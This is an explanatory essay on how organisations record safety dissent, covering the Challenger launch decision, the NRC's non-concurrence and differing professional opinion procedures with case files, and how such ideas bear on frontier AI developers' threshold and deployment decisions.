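# Recording dissent in safety decisions: nuclear and aerospace procedures and the practice of AI developers

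## Why record a disagreement about safety, and what ways are there to do it?

A dissent in a safety decision is a reasoned disagreement by someone who took part in the decision or knows enough to judge it. Some organisations that run or regulate dangerous technology have written procedures for handling dissent. The best known are those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, and NASA. Daniel Van Schooten and Nick Schwellenbach found in *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), that organisations often create such procedures after a disaster, scandal or other failure. The NRC set up its main procedure in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and NASA added channels after it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Companies that build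 the most capable AI systems now make safety decisions too, often with little evidence and a release date in mind. Their arrangements for staff who disagree are recent, and the companies largely designed them themselves.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that made the boosters, had advised against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed that evening from the testimony of the people involved.

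The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). By Thiokol's calculation, no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53 °F (12 °C), and on that flight, a year earlier, soot had blown past the first ring. Cold stiffens rubber, and the engineers feared that the first ring would take longer to press into the gap. By then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to seal it. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, likened it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. At 8.45 pm Thiokol began a telephone conference with the launch site in Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch below 53 °F.

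George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, answered that he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, disputed the reasoning, and someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75 °F had shown soot too. NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not. He had been trying to get better data since October. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice, then asked for five minutes off the line.

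The break was meant to last five minutes but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out a handwritten rationale for launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly explained afterwards that he had had his say and accepted a manager's right to hear an engineer and decide otherwise.

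Lund explained his reversal in his testimony. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, he said, but that night the company found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and it could not. He noticed the change only days later.

The people with final authority heard none of this. Mulloy and Reinartz were at the third level of shuttle management, below Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, at the second, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, at the first. One of Reinartz's deputies had urged him to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz told the Commission that he himself had decided not to. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the spent boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the seals a third-level issue that his level had resolved. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch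 site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

The Commission thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch that day had they known all the facts. That judgement relies on what officials said after seven people had died, when few would have claimed that they would have gone ahead, so it deserves some discount. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, disputes the Commission's emphasis on bad communication. According to the chapter, Marshall's managers had studied the joint for years, believed it was safe because many test firings had gone cleanly, and had told their superiors so. If that is right, the argument for putting dissent on paper gets stronger, because a manager who honestly believes a problem is solved has no reason to raise it with his superiors and will screen out the objection in good faith.

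### What a written dissent could have done

Kilminster faxed his recommendation to NASA, and William Lucas, the director of Marshall, saw it at about five the next morning, together with an assurance that everyone now agreed. According to *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* (Los Angeles Times, February 1986), Kilminster conceded in the fax that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, called the temperature data inconclusive, and relied on the second ring to seal if the first did not. NASA had formally stopped counting on that second ring about three years earlier. Kilminster did not mention the engineers who still objected. If a single page from Boisjoly and Thompson had been attached, Lucas would have learned that there was no agreement and which step in the reasoning was weak. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known how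 many of the engineers opposed it.

Writing an objection down also makes its meaning clear. After an earlier call that evening, Reinartz's deputy thought that Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought that the company was only raising questions. There was a similar misunderstanding the next morning, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division later testified that this meant "unsafe to fly", but Aldrich had heard a reservation, not a request to stop, and the Commission itself could not conclude that Rockwell had recommended against the launch. One member, General Kutyna, said that the question at a launch conference is go or no-go, and "maybe" is not an answer. Rockwell would have had to choose if it had been asked to answer that question on a form.

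A rule that someone must answer the dissent in writing serves a different purpose. It makes whoever overrules the objection give a reason, and so state the standard of proof they are using. Under questioning by Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, Boisjoly said he had been looking for proof that the seal would fail, proof that earlier flights made it impossible to give. Nobody had said that this was the standard. A manager who had to write "we will launch because the engineers have not proved that the seal will fail" might well have reconsidered.

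Recording a disagreement also preserves evidence of it. Thiokol's charts survived, so nobody disputes the first recommendation, but accounts of what followed rest on memory and conflict. Mason and Lund recalled a calm discussion of the engineering, while Boisjoly recalled management under heavy pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch consent and that Kilminster signed in his place. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such papers anyway. A Thiokol official said fifteen engineers stayed opposed, while Boisjoly remembered only himself and Thompson continuing to argue. Both accounts may be true, but nobody had asked everyone present for their position.

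A dated record proves that the dissenter spoke up, which can help him if his employer retaliates. It also identifies him as the person who objected. A State Department case shows both effects. In 1978 a board found that an ambassador had retaliated against a labour officer, Arthur Purcell, for messages sent through the department's dissent channel. The board struck several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but his superiors had already pushed him into retirement.

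Writing alone does not achieve any of this, because the reader of an ordinary memo decides whether it goes any further. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, criticized the joint design in memos in 1978 and 1979 and called for a redesign, but managers kept the design because the test firings showed no leaks. Boisjoly wrote to Lund about the joint on 31 July 1985, with a copy to McDonald, according to the Online Ethics Center, an online collection of cases in engineering ethics.

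### Five things an objector can do

The word "dissent" gets used for several acts that differ a good deal in what they oblige other people to do.

Boisjoly and Thompson made an informal objection in the caucus, and nobody had a duty to write it down, answer it or pass it on. Most disagreements end at this stage, often satisfactorily, and POGO points out that an organisation whose leaders welcome disagreement has less need of special channels. A recorded dissent puts the disagreement and its reasons into the organisation's own files, tied to the decision, which can still go ahead the same day.

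A right to appeal gives someone whose objection was rejected a fresh decision from a person above the one who rejected it. At the US Department of Energy, for example, employees of the contractors that run its laboratories can appeal to headquarters, which matters because the first person to decide may be a manager at the same contractor. NASA's mission managers had asked their team to telephone if any problem came up before the launch, but an employee who accepts such an invitation goes over his boss's head with no rule giving him the right to do so.

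A veto stops the decision. Thiokol, as a company, had one, because NASA policy would have required a postponement if it had refused its consent, the Los Angeles Times reported. The argument on the telephone was therefore about whether Thiokol would use its veto, and the pressure fell on the few managers who held it. The Commission found that they gave way "in order to accommodate a major customer". A veto can be lost this way in half an hour, and because no dissent was recorded beside it, the engineers' objection then had no separate place in the process.

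Whistleblowing means reporting a suspected danger or wrongdoing to a protected recipient, often outside the chain of command. McDonald came close to it when he told the Commission, in a closed session that February, that he and other engineers had never agreed the launch was safe. This information reached people who would act on it about two weeks after the accident. The law also treats whistleblowers and dissenters differently. US statutes protect federal employees who disclose certain dangers or breaches of law, but a professional who thinks his agency has weighed the evidence badly may be alleging neither. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles reprisal complaints from federal staff, told POGO it was "untested" whether the statutes cover someone who uses a dissent channel.

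### Channels that report and channels that resolve

Van Schooten and Schwellenbach also distinguish reporting channels from resolution channels. A reporting channel makes sure leaders know about a dissenting view. The standard example is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War. An employee's message goes straight to the policy planning staff in the Secretary of State's office. A reply usually comes within 60 days, but it need not engage with the argument. A resolution channel requires the agency to investigate the disagreement and decide which view it will hold. The NRC has one for challenging positions already in force, with a separate procedure for drafts, and NASA's procedure is also a resolution channel.

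Resolution takes longer and more of senior people's time, and in POGO's judgement it is much more likely to produce an identifiable change. Some of that advantage probably comes from the subject matter. A panel of engineers can often find out whether a seal works at a given temperature, but no panel can settle what the United States should have done in Vietnam. The author also tends to lose his anonymity under resolution, because investigators need to question him.

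Thiokol's engineers had less than twelve hours before the launch and no reporting channel that would reach Aldrich before morning. A review lasting months would have been useless to them. Which kind of channel is better depends on how soon the decision takes effect and whether anyone can undo it.

### The decisions that AI developers make

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Nobody fully knows what such a model can do until people test it, and some of its capabilities may be dangerous. Several developers have therefore published a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they worry about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The framework sets the level at which each capability becomes a concern, and specifies what safeguards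 a model needs once it reaches that level and who in the company decides. The companies write these policies themselves and can amend them.

Two decisions under a safety framework matter most for dissent. A threshold determination is the developer's decision on whether a model has reached one of the framework's capability levels. Suppose a model answers laboratory questions better than most biologists, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps a beginner do the bench work. One researcher thinks the model has reached the level, another thinks it hasn't, and the company has to decide. A deployment decision is the decision to release the model to customers or use it inside the company, and it includes accepting any risk that remains despite the safeguards. A person can agree with the threshold determination and still oppose the deployment, for instance because she thinks the safeguards are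 too easy to get around.

In the threshold case, as in the argument about 53 °F, the decision concerns conditions that the tests didn't cover, so much depends on who has to prove what. Thin evidence favours release if staff must show that the model is dangerous, but it favours waiting if the company must show that the model is safe.

### Captured, preserved, disclosed

Any of these procedures, in a space agency or in an AI company, can be judged by whether it captures a disagreement, preserves it and discloses it. To capture a disagreement, someone has to write it down at the time, with its reasons, as part of the record of the decision. To preserve it, the organisation has to keep that record unaltered, where a later reviewer can find it even if the author has left. To disclose it, the organisation has to show it first to the person who gives final approval, then to an outside reviewer such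 as a regulator or an accident board, and then to the public. A procedure can inform one of these audiences without informing the others.

On the night of 27 January 1986, the faxed charts recorded Thiokol's first recommendation, but nothing recorded the opposition that remained after the reversal. In a State Department case, the department had a record of the dissent but withheld it from Congress. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who handled Cyprus for the department, criticised American policy there in a message through the Dissent Channel. When a House committee subpoenaed the message the next year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead. The original became public only after more than thirty years and a lawsuit.

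The tests can conflict. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador, told POGO that people will not write the truth on politically charged matters if they fear it will come out. If he is right, requiring every dissent to be published would reduce the number of dissents. The NRC lets dissenters say whether they want their case made public, with or without their name, and management then decides what to withhold.

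## How can an NRC employee refuse to sign a document?

Before the NRC issues a letter, an inspection report or a safety evaluation, the draft goes to the people who wrote it and the people whose field it touches. Each of them signs in a block of names on the agency's own copy. A manager, called the document signer, signs last and issues the document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* reproduces the block from an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, which ten inspectors and supervisors had reviewed in draft.

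The NRC calls signing off on a document concurrence. By concurring, a reviewer accepts that the technical content in her area is accurate, that the document's approach is appropriate and that it fits the agency's programmes and policies. A reviewer who doesn't accept this can ask the NRC to take her name off the concurrence list, or she can formally non-concur. Management Directive 10.158, revised in November 2020, gives the rules for both (NRC, 2020).

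An employee who comes off the concurrence list leaves less of a record than one who files a non-concurrence. The NRC deletes the employee's block from the official copy, so a later reader cannot see that anyone declined to sign. The employee's supervisor has to tell the signer and the other reviewers about the disagreement before the document goes out, but nobody has to write it down or answer it. A non-concurrence produces a file with the objection, a manager's signature and usually a written reply. Managers are not allowed to take employees off the list to stop them from filing one.

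### Why the NRC added a procedure for drafts

The NRC's older procedure, the differing professional opinion, applies to positions the agency has already established. By then a company may be acting on the agency's letter, and managers have a decision to defend. On 29 November 2006 the executive director for operations, who heads the NRC's staff, issued an interim policy for objections to documents still in draft. The NRC (2014) replaced it with a full directive on 14 March 2014, after feedback from employees and an audit by the agency's inspector general.

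The directive's stated aims were that everyone in the concurrence chain would hear, understand and consider an objection in time for it to inform the decision, and that all offices would handle objections in the same way. The 2014 text introduced a tracking number for each case and defined the job of a programme manager to oversee the process. Staff were also to file "in good faith for genuine concerns", a phrase the NRC dropped in 2020.

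### Who may file, and the conversation that comes first

Almost any NRC employee, technical or administrative, may non-concur on a draft that has entered formal concurrence if she wrote it, was assigned to contribute to it or review it, or is named in its concurrence block. Contractors and Commissioners may not file a non-concurrence, nor may a lawyer who is representing the agency in the dispute that the document concerns. The NRC also excludes documents about personnel matters and union bargaining, and it sends allegations of fraud or misconduct to the inspector general.

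An engineer in another division who spots a mistake therefore has no right to file. She can ask to take part if she has information that would improve the decision, and management decides whether to let her. A signer who has heard about a disagreement can also invite the person who disagrees to use the process, which may be easier than facing a formal challenge after the document is issued.

The employee must normally talk to her supervisor before she files. The NRC waives this requirement only in "extenuating circumstances", which the directive does not define. The requirement makes sense because a conversation can quickly fix a problem such as an ambiguous sentence, but it also means that an employee who distrusts her supervisor usually has to raise her concern with him first.

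If talking fails, the employee tells her supervisor and the document signer that she intends to non-concur, and normally has five business days to submit the form. The Differing Views Program Manager then checks that she and the document qualify. At this stage the manager may also bring her and the decision-maker together to try again to reach agreement, which the NRC calls rapid resolution. The case closes if the two agree on a way forward and she withdraws her non-concurrence, which only she can do.

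### Form 757, part by part

The employee fills in Section A of NRC Form 757, where she identifies the draft, gives her reasons, describes the possible effect on the agency's mission and proposes alternatives. The instructions with the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019) advise her to relate that effect to the agency's strategic goals, for instance as a higher risk that a large amount of radioactive material will escape. She should refer to colleagues by job title, not by name, to avoid a chilling effect. People who object for the same reasons can share one form.

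In Section A, she also chooses whether to ask management to consider making the form public and whether to request a written evaluation. Unless she requests the evaluation, no manager has to reply in writing.

The employee's immediate supervisor completes Section B. He must read her objection and sign to confirm that he has, whether or not she asked for a written evaluation. If she did, he also adds his comments. A supervisor who agrees with her can non-concur in the same section.

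A coordinator completes Section C. The approver, a more senior manager, appoints the coordinator or does the job himself. The coordinator first drafts a summary of the issues and sends it to the employee, who marks it up until they agree on the wording. This makes it hard for managers to answer a weaker objection than the one she made. The coordinator then writes an evaluation that explains the agency's reasons in enough detail for an outsider to follow. If the NRC changes nothing in the draft document, he has to write down why. The managers at Thiokol never gave Boisjoly and Thompson such an answer.

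The approver signs Section C to certify that he considered the objection. Under the 2019 instructions, the approver was normally the document signer, so the manager who wanted to issue a document also ruled on the objection to it. Since the NRC revised the directive in 2020, the approver has normally been the senior executive one step above the signer. The improvement is small because both are in the same line of management, and the directive does not require a reviewer from outside it.

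### Can the NRC issue the document anyway?

The coordinator must send the draft round again with all three sections of the form, so that every reviewer sees the objection and the reply. Reviewers who have already signed may withdraw their concurrence and ask for more discussion. The approver can pause the review of the draft while the coordinator works or let it continue. The objector can still sign if the changes satisfy her. If they don't, the approver signs Section C over her objection and notifies the document signer, who can then issue the document. The objector must still do the work that her job assigns her under the decision she opposed.

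An objecting employee can delay a document but cannot stop it. The signer should normally wait until the approver has signed Section C. In the "rare circumstance" that the document can't wait, the signer must, before signing, coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. The 2020 text has no fixed time limit. The process follows the draft's due date, which signers are supposed to extend where necessary, and managers may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. In March 2026 the agency adopted a target of 11 to 15 business days, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026).

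Under the directive, an employee can appeal only a refusal to accept a filing. The programme manager must explain the refusal in writing, and the employee can appeal it to the director of the Office of Enforcement. She cannot appeal the approver's decision on the substance, but once the document is issued, she can raise the same point again as a differing professional opinion.

When an office director sends a paper to the executive director, or the executive director sends one to the Commission, the sender must enclose the non-concurrence form but may choose whether to mention the objection in the paper itself. In one NRC paper on changes to the reactor inspection programme, the staff mentioned a non-concurrence about the criteria for deciding whether an inspector's finding is more than minor. The Commission approved the changes, including the new criteria, in a memorandum of 25 March 2026,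 the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

### Who can read the form, and when

The NRC keeps every non-concurrence form as an official record for as long as it keeps the disputed document, even if the employee withdraws her objection during the review. If she leaves the agency, the review continues based on what she wrote. When an objector eventually concurs, the NRC removes every sign of the non-concurrence from the official copy of the document, so readers can learn of the disagreement only from the form filed with it.

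The form normally enters the agency's document system only when the case is complete, after the decision. Other NRC staff can usually read it then. Management normally considers publishing it only if the employee asked for both a written evaluation and publication. Otherwise, or if she discontinues the case, the form stays internal, although people outside the agency can still request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

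Some outsiders can hear of an objection earlier. An employee may discuss an open case in detail before the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, even in a public meeting, if she coordinates with her managers. When the NRC seeks public comment on a draft and the related form is already public, its notice must refer to the non-concurrence. Congress can also request non-concurrences. In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned the NRC's chairman about the agency's rewriting of its regulations and asked for records, including non-concurrences, within 15 days.

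### Three paragraphs about a gas-cooled reactor

A 2013 case shows a technical argument from beginning to end. Donald Carlson and two other senior project managers non-concurred on an assessment they had helped produce and had already signed. Their file, NCP-2013-015, opens with an older edition of the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* that has the same three main sections.

The assessment covered a gas-cooled reactor that the US Department of Energy was planning. In a paper on which accidents the design should have to withstand, the department had cited the Commission's 1990 goal of keeping the frequency of core damage at a plant below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or once in ten thousand years of operation. Carlson and his colleagues thought the department had used the figure misleadingly. They wanted the NRC to add that a plant can meet the goal only if each accident contributing to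 the total "has a frequency well below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year".

This is because the goal limits the combined frequency of all accidents. If ten kinds of accident contributed equally, each would have to stay below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for the total to stay below 10⁻⁴. Someone who applied the total limit to each accident separately could leave out accidents that matter. The three had also found a later Commission memo, from 2004, which a commissioner had taken to mean that designers should consider initiating events with frequencies down to about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

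They did not think that either memo applied directly to the gas-cooled design. Both concerned light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind, whose cores can suffer extensive damage quickly once uncovered. Future applicants intended to show that a gas-cooled core would degrade slowly and only a little. The three worried that later NRC staff, who mostly knew light-water reactors, might notice that the assessment had passed over the department's faulty logic and trust the rest of it less. The proposed remedy was three paragraphs of clarification.

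The division director had already rejected the proposed paragraphs before the three employees filed their objection. In Section B their supervisor agreed with the director, writing that the document did not commit the agency to anything, was already clear enough and was not worth delaying. Unrelated revisions then delayed the document. In Section C the NRC acknowledged that its main reason for refusing no longer applied, and agreed to add the first two paragraphs as proposed and the third with adjustments. The employees got their text because adding it would no longer delay the document, and no manager conceded that it was needed. The handwritten cover page still appears to show that only one of the three concurred in the end, and nobody recorded why the other two did not.

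### A letter that went unchanged

The 31-page file behind the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2025) records a sharper dispute, although the NRC redacted most of the engineering before publishing it. In September 2024 the reactor company GE-Hitachi asked the NRC to interpret a rule for its BWRX-300 design. The readable text suggests the disagreement was over the meaning of "safe shutdown" in the definition of safety-related equipment, which must meet special quality requirements. The definition includes equipment that a plant relies on, during and after the accidents it is designed to withstand, to "shut down the reactor and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition".

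Managers in the NRC's Division of New and Renewed Licenses told technical staff to draft a reply. Three of the staff involved, senior nuclear engineers Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan and branch chief Rebecca Patton, refused to concur. A fourth engineer, John Lehning, helped write the objection but was not on the concurrence list, so he is listed in the attachment and not among those filing.

In a 17-page attachment to Section A, the staff argued that the managers had relied only on the wording of the rule and ignored its purpose, its context and about fifty years of consistent licensing practice. They checked the precedents GE-Hitachi cited and found that none supported the company. They also argued that NRC staff have no authority to reinterpret a regulation by letter, and that a change that could affect every operating reactor needed public notice and an assessment of its costs and benefits.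 They suggested that the company could apply for an exemption instead.

Section B added very little. One supervisor wrote that he had no responsibility for the letter but supported his employee's participation. Another wrote that he had read and understood the objection. Patton, who supervised another objector and had herself helped file the non-concurrence, wrote that she agreed with it.

Greg Bowman, the approver, signed the reply on 14 July 2025, about three months after the date on the form. An expert from the NRC's research office had advised him, and agency lawyers had reviewed the letter. Bowman concluded that the managers had interpreted the rule and its history correctly. He did not go through the precedents in detail, reasoning that companies often choose to do more than a rule demands, so their past practice cannot show what it requires.

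That is a good answer to evidence about what companies chose to do, but it does not address the staff's other claim, that the NRC itself had stated its interpretation repeatedly, beginning with a 1975 letter to General Electric. Bowman may have addressed that claim in his discussion of the rule's history, but the NRC redacted much of that discussion. On the effect on other reactors, he wrote that the agency would judge future applications on their merits. The published reply contains no assessment of costs and benefits.

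Bowman decided that the letter needed no change, and the staff continued to non-concur. The NRC released the file with everyone's names. An outsider can see who objected, who overruled them and most of the argument about procedure, but cannot check the engineering.

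## What happens when an NRC employee challenges a decision already made?

Once Greg Bowman had ruled on the BWRX-300 letter, the staff who refused to concur had no further way to change the draft. After the NRC issues such a letter, an employee can still challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion (DPO), which a panel of colleagues examines. Management Directive 10.159, as revised in July 2023, describes the original, longer procedure (NRC, 2023). The agency has since cut the timetable to a fraction of its former length and told Congress that it was abolishing the appeal.

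### Who may file, and what the form asks for

Any NRC employee, including supervisors and managers, may file a differing professional opinion (DPO), and so may the agency's contractors. Staff on limited appointments in confidential or policy-making jobs may not, nor may the Commissioners and litigating lawyers who are also barred from non-concurring. Filers don't need to have worked on the document, so an engineer who had no right to non-concur on a draft can file a DPO once the document is issued.

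The employee can challenge only an established position, meaning one the agency has set out in a signed and dated document. The subject can be technical, legal or policy-related, or administrative if it bears on the agency's mission. The NRC excludes the same subjects as it does for non-concurrences, and it does not reopen an issue it has already considered under the programme unless the employee has significant new information.

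NRC Form 680 requires more information than the non-concurrence form. The employee summarises the position she disputes, identifies the document that established it and explains how her view differs. She assesses what will happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view, and proposes alternatives. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Because the NRC expects people to talk first, she must name those she has discussed the issue with or state what prevented discussion. She lists the expertise a reviewer would need, and may name people she would like on the panel, in order of preference. She can do this during working hours, for an amount of time she agrees with her supervisor.

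An employee who wants to hide her identity can give an unsigned differing professional opinion (DPO) to a manager who agrees to act for her and pass questions back and forth. The NRC does not guarantee that her identity will stay hidden, since someone may still request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. It does not accept a DPO if nobody knows who wrote it.

### A panel that the objector helps to choose

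The Differing Views Program Manager, who also handles non-concurrences, screens the filing with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The two can consult a "Tiger Team", a list of specialists from across the agency who can assess an issue quickly. The manager can also try rapid resolution, an attempt at early agreement that the NRC also uses for non-concurrences. If the manager turns the filing down, he must explain why and suggest other routes, but the directive provides no appeal against a refusal. If the filing appears to reveal an immediate danger to the public, he alerts senior officials, who are supposed to act as they see fit.

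An accepted differing professional opinion (DPO) normally goes to a panel of three. The programme manager sets up the panel with the employee, the official who will decide the case and the director of the Office of Enforcement. One member normally comes from the employee's list of proposed members. The chair is a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from outside the office deciding the case, and must not be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over her, and the NRC excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position. Only the executive director for operations can approve exceptions to these rules.

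The panel is considerably more independent than the manager who rules on a non-concurrence, because that manager is in the signer's own chain of command. But the panel's members are normally NRC staff, and the employee has a say over only one of the three seats. Her nominee can make sure the other members understand her argument but cannot decide the outcome alone.

The panel first meets the employee and writes a short summary of the issues, which it sends her for comment and agreement. If she doesn't reply within ten business days, the panel goes ahead using her filing. The summary then sets the scope of the case, and nobody can add an issue unless the deciding official and the director of the Office of Enforcement both approve. The panel should disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. It can interview staff, search the records, consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor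 Safeguards and bring in specialists from outside the agency, such as the national laboratories. Its report must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow the reasoning.

### The decision and the appeal

The panel only advises. The director of the office, or the administrator of the region, that issued the disputed document normally decides the challenge, and either can delegate the decision to a deputy. The deciding official can reject the panel's conclusions but must give the employee written reasons. Those reasons and the panel's report are kept in the same file, so a later reader can compare them. An official who fully agrees with the employee from the start can skip the panel.

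Under the 2023 directive, an employee could appeal the decision and was supposed to focus on its technical flaws. The executive director for operations heard most appeals, and the Commission heard those from offices that report directly to it. The official who had made the first decision supplied a written statement on the contested points. Whoever heard the appeal could choose how to review the case and did not have to appoint another panel. The ruling was final, and the employee still had to do the work assigned to her under it. Contractors had no right of appeal.

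The NRC set a target for each stage, in business days:

| Stage | Who acts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Programme manager, employee and deciding official | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | The same people and the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Office director or regional administrator | 30 |
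| Filing an appeal | Employee | 15 |
| Ruling on the appeal | Executive director or Commission | 77 |

The stages up to the decision were scheduled to take 135 business days, and an appeal could add another 92, so a case that ran the full course on schedule would have taken about eleven months. These timelines were goals that senior officials could extend, and the NRC warned its staff against letting the schedule override a thorough review. The directive has no provision for suspending the disputed position while a case is under way.

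### Who sees the file, and what protects its author

While a case is open, other employees can see its subject on an internal website, but only those who need the filing and the panel's report receive them. When the case closes, the programme manager combines the filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into one file, which other staff can normally read and the NRC keeps for 30 years.

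The employee can ask management to consider publishing the file, with or without her name. The official who decided the case makes the final decision on which parts to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. An official who has overruled the panel therefore controls how much of its report the public sees, at least until someone requests the file under the Freedom of Information Act. If the employee withdraws her DPO, the NRC keeps the file but leaves it off the internal website. The deciding official may still pursue the issue without her.

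The directive forbids reprisal by managers and colleagues, defining it as "harassment, intimidation, retaliation, or discrimination". The ban protects the employee who filed, panel members and other participants. Managers must not lower an employee's performance rating for taking part, and those who retaliate or discourage people from filing may face discipline. They can still pursue an unrelated personnel action against someone who has filed, so a dispute about reprisal may depend on whether the action was unrelated.

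An employee who thinks she has suffered reprisal can go to another manager, use the agency's own retaliation procedure, file a grievance, or complain to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. The 2023 list of these options includes the grievance procedure in the NRC's agreement with its staff union, but that procedure may no longer be available. In August 2025 the NRC (2025) removed references to that agreement from its directive on how it writes directives, citing an executive order that excludes some agencies from federal labour-relations programmes.

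### How a DPO differs from a non-concurrence

A non-concurrence can still change a draft that nobody outside the agency relies on, whereas an employee who files a DPO is asking the agency to reverse itself. A reversal is harder to get, but she gets the panel, and every DPO that reaches a decision ends with written reasons, whether or not she asked for them.

Neither a non-concurrence nor a differing professional opinion (DPO) gives the employee a veto. A previous hearing on the same point would bar a DPO, but an earlier non-concurrence doesn't count as one. The same rule on enclosing the file with papers for the executive director or the Commission applies to both procedures.

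### From "views" to a single procedure

The NRC used to have two linked procedures, an informal one for "differing professional views" and a formal one for "differing professional opinions". NUREG-1414, an early panel review, covered both and proposed changes to the two chapters of the agency's manual that dealt with them. Management Directive 10.159, "Differing Professional Views or Opinions", later covered the subject. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the arrangement in its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*. A special panel of four senior managers and a union representative, the first such panel since 1994, also reviewed it. The NRC asked that panel to identify employees who had not been properly recognized for filings that helped the agency.

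The 2004 revision left a single procedure with an appeal and already gave the executive director the final decision in most cases. The NRC (2015) then set an overall goal of 120 days for handling a case. It still defined a differing professional opinion (DPO) as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that differs from the agency's. The 2023 edition dropped the word "conscientious", so the definition no longer refers to the author's state of mind. It also lengthened the goal to 135 business days, introduced rapid resolution and the Tiger Team, and allowed deputies to decide cases.

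### Diablo Canyon

The programme's best-known case concerns Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's resident inspector there, challenged how the agency had handled new research on nearby faults. A plant's licence specifies an earthquake after which the operators must still be able to shut the reactor down safely, and the methods for showing that they can. In the usual account, the research indicated that several faults close to Diablo Canyon could shake it harder than the earthquake in its licence.

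Peck argued that the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, therefore had to show, using the methods in its licence, that the safety equipment would work under the stronger shaking, or get the licence changed. He thought the NRC should not let the reactors run until the company had done so. He was asking the agency to enforce its existing rules, so he did not need to predict that the plant would fail.

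The agency replied that engineers had already checked the plant against a more severe earthquake. Geologists had discovered the Hosgri fault offshore after construction began, and the owner had to show that the plant could withstand a large earthquake on it. The NRC judged that the Hosgri analysis covered the shaking expected from the newly studied faults. On that view, shutting down the reactors would have removed no real danger, and the company had a reasonable basis for operating them while it studied the faults further.

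Peck answered that the Hosgri analysis used more lenient assumptions than the licence required for its other design earthquake. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri check and still fail the stricter one, even though the Hosgri earthquake was larger. The agency's comparison is good evidence that the plant would survive, because it rests on an actual analysis of stronger shaking. But it doesn't settle whether the owner had met the terms of its licence, and Peck's point about methods matters more to that question.

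The panel found no significant safety problem and did not support Peck. The deciding official kept the agency's position, and the executive director rejected Peck's appeal. The public learned of the challenge from the Associated Press, which reported the contents of the filing while the appeal was still open and the NRC's rules kept the documents inside the agency. The NRC later released the case file.

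### What the NRC has changed since 2025

Pressure to shorten the procedures came first from Congress. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the NRC to ensure that a differing opinion affects decisions and schedules only in proportion to its safety significance. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the agency. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025) summarises the order as requiring faster licensing, a reorganisation and fewer staff. The order also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. An employee with an open DPO can explain it to that committee in public, so a smaller committee may give dissenters less of a hearing, although the inspector general's summary mentions no requirements for the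 dissent programmes.

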